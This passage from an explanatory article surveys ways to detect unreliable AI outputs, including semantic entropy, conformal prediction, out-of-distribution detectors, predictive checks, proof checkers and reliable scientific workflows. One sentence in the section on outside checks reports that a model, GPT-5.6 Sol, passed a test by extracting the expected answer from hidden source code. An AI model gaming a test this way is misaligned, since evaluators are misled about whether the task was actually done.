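Repeated errors also made up a growing share of all errors as Qwen and Llama models got larger, because varying errors became much rarer while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. How often repeated errors occur depends on the model and the questions. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations on one question set.

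Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much worse result in *The Alignment Paradox*. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but only 0.51 after instruction tuning, which would make it almost useless for chatbots. There are reasons to doubt the 0.51. Farquhar and colleagues got 0.79 from instruction-tuned models. Huang and colleagues describe drawing repeated answers only for errors a model had made with at least 95% confidence, so their figure may apply mainly to the errors that are hardest to detect. Their tables also conflict, since tuning lowers Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52% to 42% in one but raises accuracy on both question sets in another.

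A second model can help because different models often repeat different errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. Tan and colleagues trained one classifier on the internal activity of the model that gave the answer and another on the activity of a second model reading it. When they trained on one question set and tested on the other, the AUROC for detecting repeated errors averaged 0.75 with the first classifier alone and 0.83 with both. Training the classifiers requires answers already labelled right or wrong. A second model should help less with popular misconceptions, since both models may have learned them from similar text.

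Researchers apply the same idea to reconstructed images by drawing several versions of an image and distrusting the pixels that vary most. Iagaru and colleagues warn that this is reliable only if the program draws from the right set of images. Otherwise, an invented detail may appear in every version and look certain.

### Testing intervals on simulated cases

If a program gives a range for its answer, a developer can test how often the range contains the true value. The developer draws a true value from the prior, applies the forward model to produce evidence, and has the program compute a 90% interval from that evidence. If the program uses the exact posterior, about 900 of 1,000 such intervals will contain the true value, and chance alone will rarely move the count outside 881 to 919.

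Drawing samples gives a more detailed test. Suppose the program draws nine values from its posterior for each simulated case. If the posterior is right, the true value has the same distribution as the nine draws, so it is equally likely to take any of the ten places when the developer sorts all ten numbers. If the draws are too close together, the true value will too often be the largest or the smallest. This test can reveal sampler errors, including ones like those Burns and Fridovich-Keil found in the spread of DPS samples.

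Checking calibration on simulated cases can't reveal a wrong prior, because the cases are drawn from that same prior. The courier who weighs two parcels together believes that the difference between their weights has a standard deviation of about 2.83 kg, so her 90% interval for the difference runs from −4.65 to 4.65 kg. On simulated parcels, this interval contains the true difference 90% of the time. If the standard deviation for real parcels is twice what she believes, the interval contains the true difference only 59% of the time. The check can also miss an error in the forward model, because the same model generates the simulated cases.

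A program that ignored the data and always returned the middle 90% of the prior would pass this test, so developers also need to check how wide the intervals are.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses real cases with known answers instead of simulated ones. It returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one, even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong.

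For example, suppose a clerk checks nine scans against the original paper forms. The program had given the correct digits probabilities of 98%, 96%, 93%, 90%, 84%, 77%, 65%, 48% and 25%. For a new scan, the program lists every digit to which it gives at least 25%, the lowest of the nine. It lists "3 or 8" for the smudge, because it gives those digits 70% and 30%. For a clear 3, to which it gives 97%, it lists only 3.

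The guarantee requires the ten scans to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Each scan then has the same chance of being the one whose correct digit got the lowest probability. The list omits the correct digit only if that scan is the new one, which happens at most one time in ten, so the list contains the correct digit at least 90% of the time. A worse program still meets the guarantee, but its lists are longer.

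For n checked cases and a permitted error rate α, each case gets a score of 1 minus the probability of its correct answer. The cutoff is the score in position

⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 scans and an error rate of 10%, this is the 90th smallest score, or the tenth-lowest probability.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases. Only 6% of the digits in the archive are 8s, so the lists could omit every 8 and still meet it.

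*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a version for longer answers. A program splits the answer into separate claims, scores each one and deletes those below a cutoff. The cutoff is set using the checked cases so that, for example, every remaining claim is true in at least 90% of answers. But an answer with no claims left also counts as true, and Chen and colleagues found that strict cutoffs often left little or nothing useful. They also found that the guarantee failed when the new questions differed from the checked ones or when distracting material was present.

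Such differences can lower the probability that a set contains the right answer by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event, including the event that the set contains the right answer. *C-GRPO* (2026) applies a bound of this kind to language models. For example, with a target of 88% and a distance of 0.3, the sets still contain the right answer at least 58% of the time. When a model calibrated on school maths problems was applied to GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of very hard science questions, the share of sets containing the right answer stayed well above the bound. The bound is still weak reassurance, because it can be far below the target and guarantees nothing at a distance of 1.

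The guarantee can also fail when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the settings used to run a model. They varied the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most probable answers, and the precision with which the model's weights are stored.

Suppose a model gives three choices probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%. With a cutoff of 10%, all three are in the set. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to 81%, 14% and 5%, so the third choice drops out of the set, even though it is the right answer just as often as before.

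Doula and Mühlhäuser ran eight small models at low temperature and low precision on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, with a target of 90%.

| Settings used to calculate the cutoff | Sets containing the right answer |
|---|---|
| Same as in use | 90.2% |
| Different, on average | 63.9% |
| Different, worst case | 50.8% |

These losses are larger than many others in the study because the failures were concentrated at low temperatures. Some mismatches did little harm or even raised coverage. A developer can restore the guarantee by calculating a cutoff for each possible setting and using the most permissive one, but the sets then contain more wrong answers.

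### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs scores how unusual each input is and flags those that score above a limit. Developers can set the limit so that the detector flags, say, 5% of ordinary inputs. A photograph of a cat among scanned digits should be easy to flag.

Checking for low probability does not always catch strange inputs. The most probable reading of the page of 100 smudges is all 3s, so a detector that flagged improbable pages would accept a page of 100 clear 3s, even though such a page should almost never occur.

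Training also can't guarantee that a detector will catch inputs from every new source. A detector that flags 5% of ordinary inputs accepts the other 95%. If a new source produces only inputs that the detector accepts, the detector misses all of them. Ordinary training data don't show which new sources will turn up, so any guarantee has to assume something about how unfamiliar inputs will differ from ordinary ones.

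A detector can't tell a new source from the old one if both produce exactly the same inputs, even if its designer knows about the new source in advance. If 8s start to arrive in an archive of 3s, and the blur makes them identical to the 3s, the detector must flag both equally often. If the two sources' inputs only partly overlap, the share of the new source's inputs it catches can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the two input distributions. At a false-alarm rate of 5% and a distance of 0.3, it catches at most 35%.

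A flagged answer isn't necessarily wrong either. The bedroom model that Jia and colleagues tested restored scattered missing pixels in faces almost as well as a face model did.

Some detectors look for unusual outputs instead. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2026) discusses a method by Aithal and colleagues that discards a generated sample if the diffusion model's prediction of the finished sample fluctuates too much during denoising. On artificial data, this removed 95% of hallucinated samples and kept most of the ordinary ones. Rathkopf objects that in science a result unlike the training data may be a discovery, and that it should be judged by whether it represents the world correctly.

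### Testing whether a model suits a task

Before relying on a model for a task, a user can test whether its forecasts fit real examples of that task. Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, adapted a standard statistical method, the posterior predictive check, to models that learn from examples in a prompt. It works as follows:

1. The user puts some examples in the prompt and keeps others back.
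2. The model extends the prompt with examples of its own, which narrows down the explanations that still fit.
3. The model generates a new data set from this longer prompt.
4. The user compares the model's log loss on the new data set with its log loss on the held-back examples.

Repeating the last three steps many times gives a p-value, the share of generated data sets on which the loss is at least as high as on the real examples. A very small p-value means the model predicts the real examples worse than it predicts nearly all the data sets it generates, so the model probably doesn't suit the task.

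For example, after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, the forecaster who allows only 30% and 60% coins is almost certain that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. Suppose another 100 tosses, held back for the check, also contain 50 heads. A 60% coin produces 50 heads or fewer in only about 2.7% of such runs. This p-value is below a cutoff of 5%, so the check catches the mistake. With only 20 held-back tosses and 10 heads, the p-value is 24%, so the check misses it.

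A test based on the forecaster's loss would also miss a coin that lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 60%. The loss is lower on heads than on tails, so 70 heads in 100 tosses give a lower loss than data generated from the forecast usually do, and the p-value is about 98%. A user who worries about this could compare the number of heads directly with the number forecast.

Jesson and colleagues tested the check on Llama-2 7B with four tasks. The model does well on two of them, judging film reviews and sorting news by topic. It barely beats guessing on the other two, one of which is deciding whether two medical questions mean the same thing. The check distinguished the easy tasks from the hard ones better than chance at every cutoff they tried, from 1% to 50%.

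In another test, a model trained on photographs of house numbers completed half-hidden images of house numbers, handwritten digits and objects, the last also from photographs. At every cutoff, the check identified the unfamiliar image sets with an accuracy above two-thirds. Calling every image set unfamiliar would give an accuracy of exactly two-thirds.

The held-back examples must come from the same task as the new question. Even then, a good result on the task as a whole doesn't show that any one answer is right. The theory behind the check also assumes that the order of the examples doesn't affect the model. This is only roughly true of real language models, as the martingale test showed.

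### Checking against something outside the model

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines by fixed rules of logic. It accepts a valid proof of a theorem unlike anything in the model's training data, and rejects a plausible but faulty proof of a familiar one. The training data affect how often the model finds a valid proof, but not the checker's verdict. They also have no effect on the result of running a program or weighing a parcel.

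Such a check confirms only what it covers. Suppose someone wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which no one has proved. If they write "odd numbers" instead of "primes" in the formal statement, the checker will accept an easy proof of a trivial fact. Similarly, a sorting program that deletes repeated numbers will pass every test in which no number appears twice. A model can also pass a test without doing the task, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the expected answer from hidden source code.

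How likely an answer that passes a test is to be right depends on how often wrong answers pass and how often the model is right. Suppose every right answer passes and 1% of wrong answers do. If the model is right on half its attempts, 99% of the answers that pass are right. If it is right once in 1,000 attempts, only about 9% are. The training distribution affects how often the model is right, so it still matters unless the test rejects every wrong answer.

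One way to check a reconstructed image is to apply the forward model to it and compare the result with the measurement. This catches invented structures that would have left a clear trace in the measurement, but it can't distinguish a 3 from an 8 if both blur into the same smudge.

Choosing between answers that fit equally well requires new evidence, such as weighing one parcel on its own or finding the paper form. The spread of possible answers, measured in imaging by the feasible-set diameter, can show in advance how far wrong a chosen answer could be.

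### Reliable workflows around unreliable outputs

The checks have different weaknesses, so using several together can catch more errors than any one of them.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between answers | Guesses that vary | Errors repeated every time | A question with one right answer |
| Intervals on simulated cases | A badly calculated posterior | A wrong prior or forward model | Real cases like the simulated ones |
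| Conformal prediction | Other answers that remain possible | Errors concentrated in a small group | Checked cases exchangeable with the new one |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | Inputs that look unusual | New causes behind ordinary-looking inputs | A visible difference between old and new inputs |
| Predictive check | A model unsuited to the task | Wrong forecasts that still have a low loss | Held-back examples of the same task |
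| Measurement, program run or proof | Violations of the tested requirement | Errors in anything else | Relevant evidence or a precise specification |

Rathkopf argues that scientists can draw reliable conclusions with a model that still hallucinates, as long as the whole workflow is reliable, including the steps that filter the model's outputs or attach warnings to them.

One of his examples is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, but the model's diffusion component sometimes gives them a compact one. Its developers reduced the problem by adding training examples that show these stretches as loose loops. The system also generates many candidate structures and ranks them, penalising extensive overlap between atoms in different chains, which is physically impossible, and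 favouring structures that expose more of the protein to the surrounding fluid, as stretches without a fixed shape usually do.

Another part of the network gives each region of the chosen structure a confidence score, which predicts how accurate that region is. On proteins absent from the training data, low scores identified the stretches with no fixed shape. A biologist can therefore use the scores to decide which parts of a structure to trust.

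SEEDS, a diffusion model for weather, starts from a few conventional forecasts and generates many more, typically 512. Its developers acknowledge that some might combine temperatures and pressures that can't occur together. SEEDS doesn't discard suspect forecasts, but if five of the 512 are impossible, they change the estimated chance of rain by at most about 1 percentage point. Generating many forecasts doesn't protect against an error that many of them share, so the developers also corrected the probabilities for bias and compared them with past weather.

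Both workflows depend on established knowledge, one of proteins and the other of the atmosphere. Rathkopf concludes that a reliable workflow may be impossible to build where such knowledge is lacking.

A language model's reconstruction of a missing page from an unknown person's diary is hard to check. A historian could reject versions that give the wrong weekday or mention something not yet invented, but thousands would remain, with different accounts of whom the writer met and what they discussed. No law of nature would help the historian choose between them. Combining them, as SEEDS combines forecasts, would only reproduce the probabilities in the model's prior.

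The historian could still measure the model's accuracy by hiding some of the surviving pages and asking it to reconstruct them. If 3% of the specific claims were true, she could attach that figure to each claim about the missing page. Her workflow would then be reliable in the sense that its stated confidence was correct, but she would learn almost nothing about what was on the page.

Even the 3% figure holds only if the missing page resembles the others. Rathkopf makes a similar point about weather forecasts, whose past accuracy is evidence of future accuracy only if one knows that the relevant conditions are alike. Meteorologists know a good deal about what those conditions are, but the historian may not know why the page is missing. If someone tore it out because of what it said, the surviving pages are a poor guide to it.
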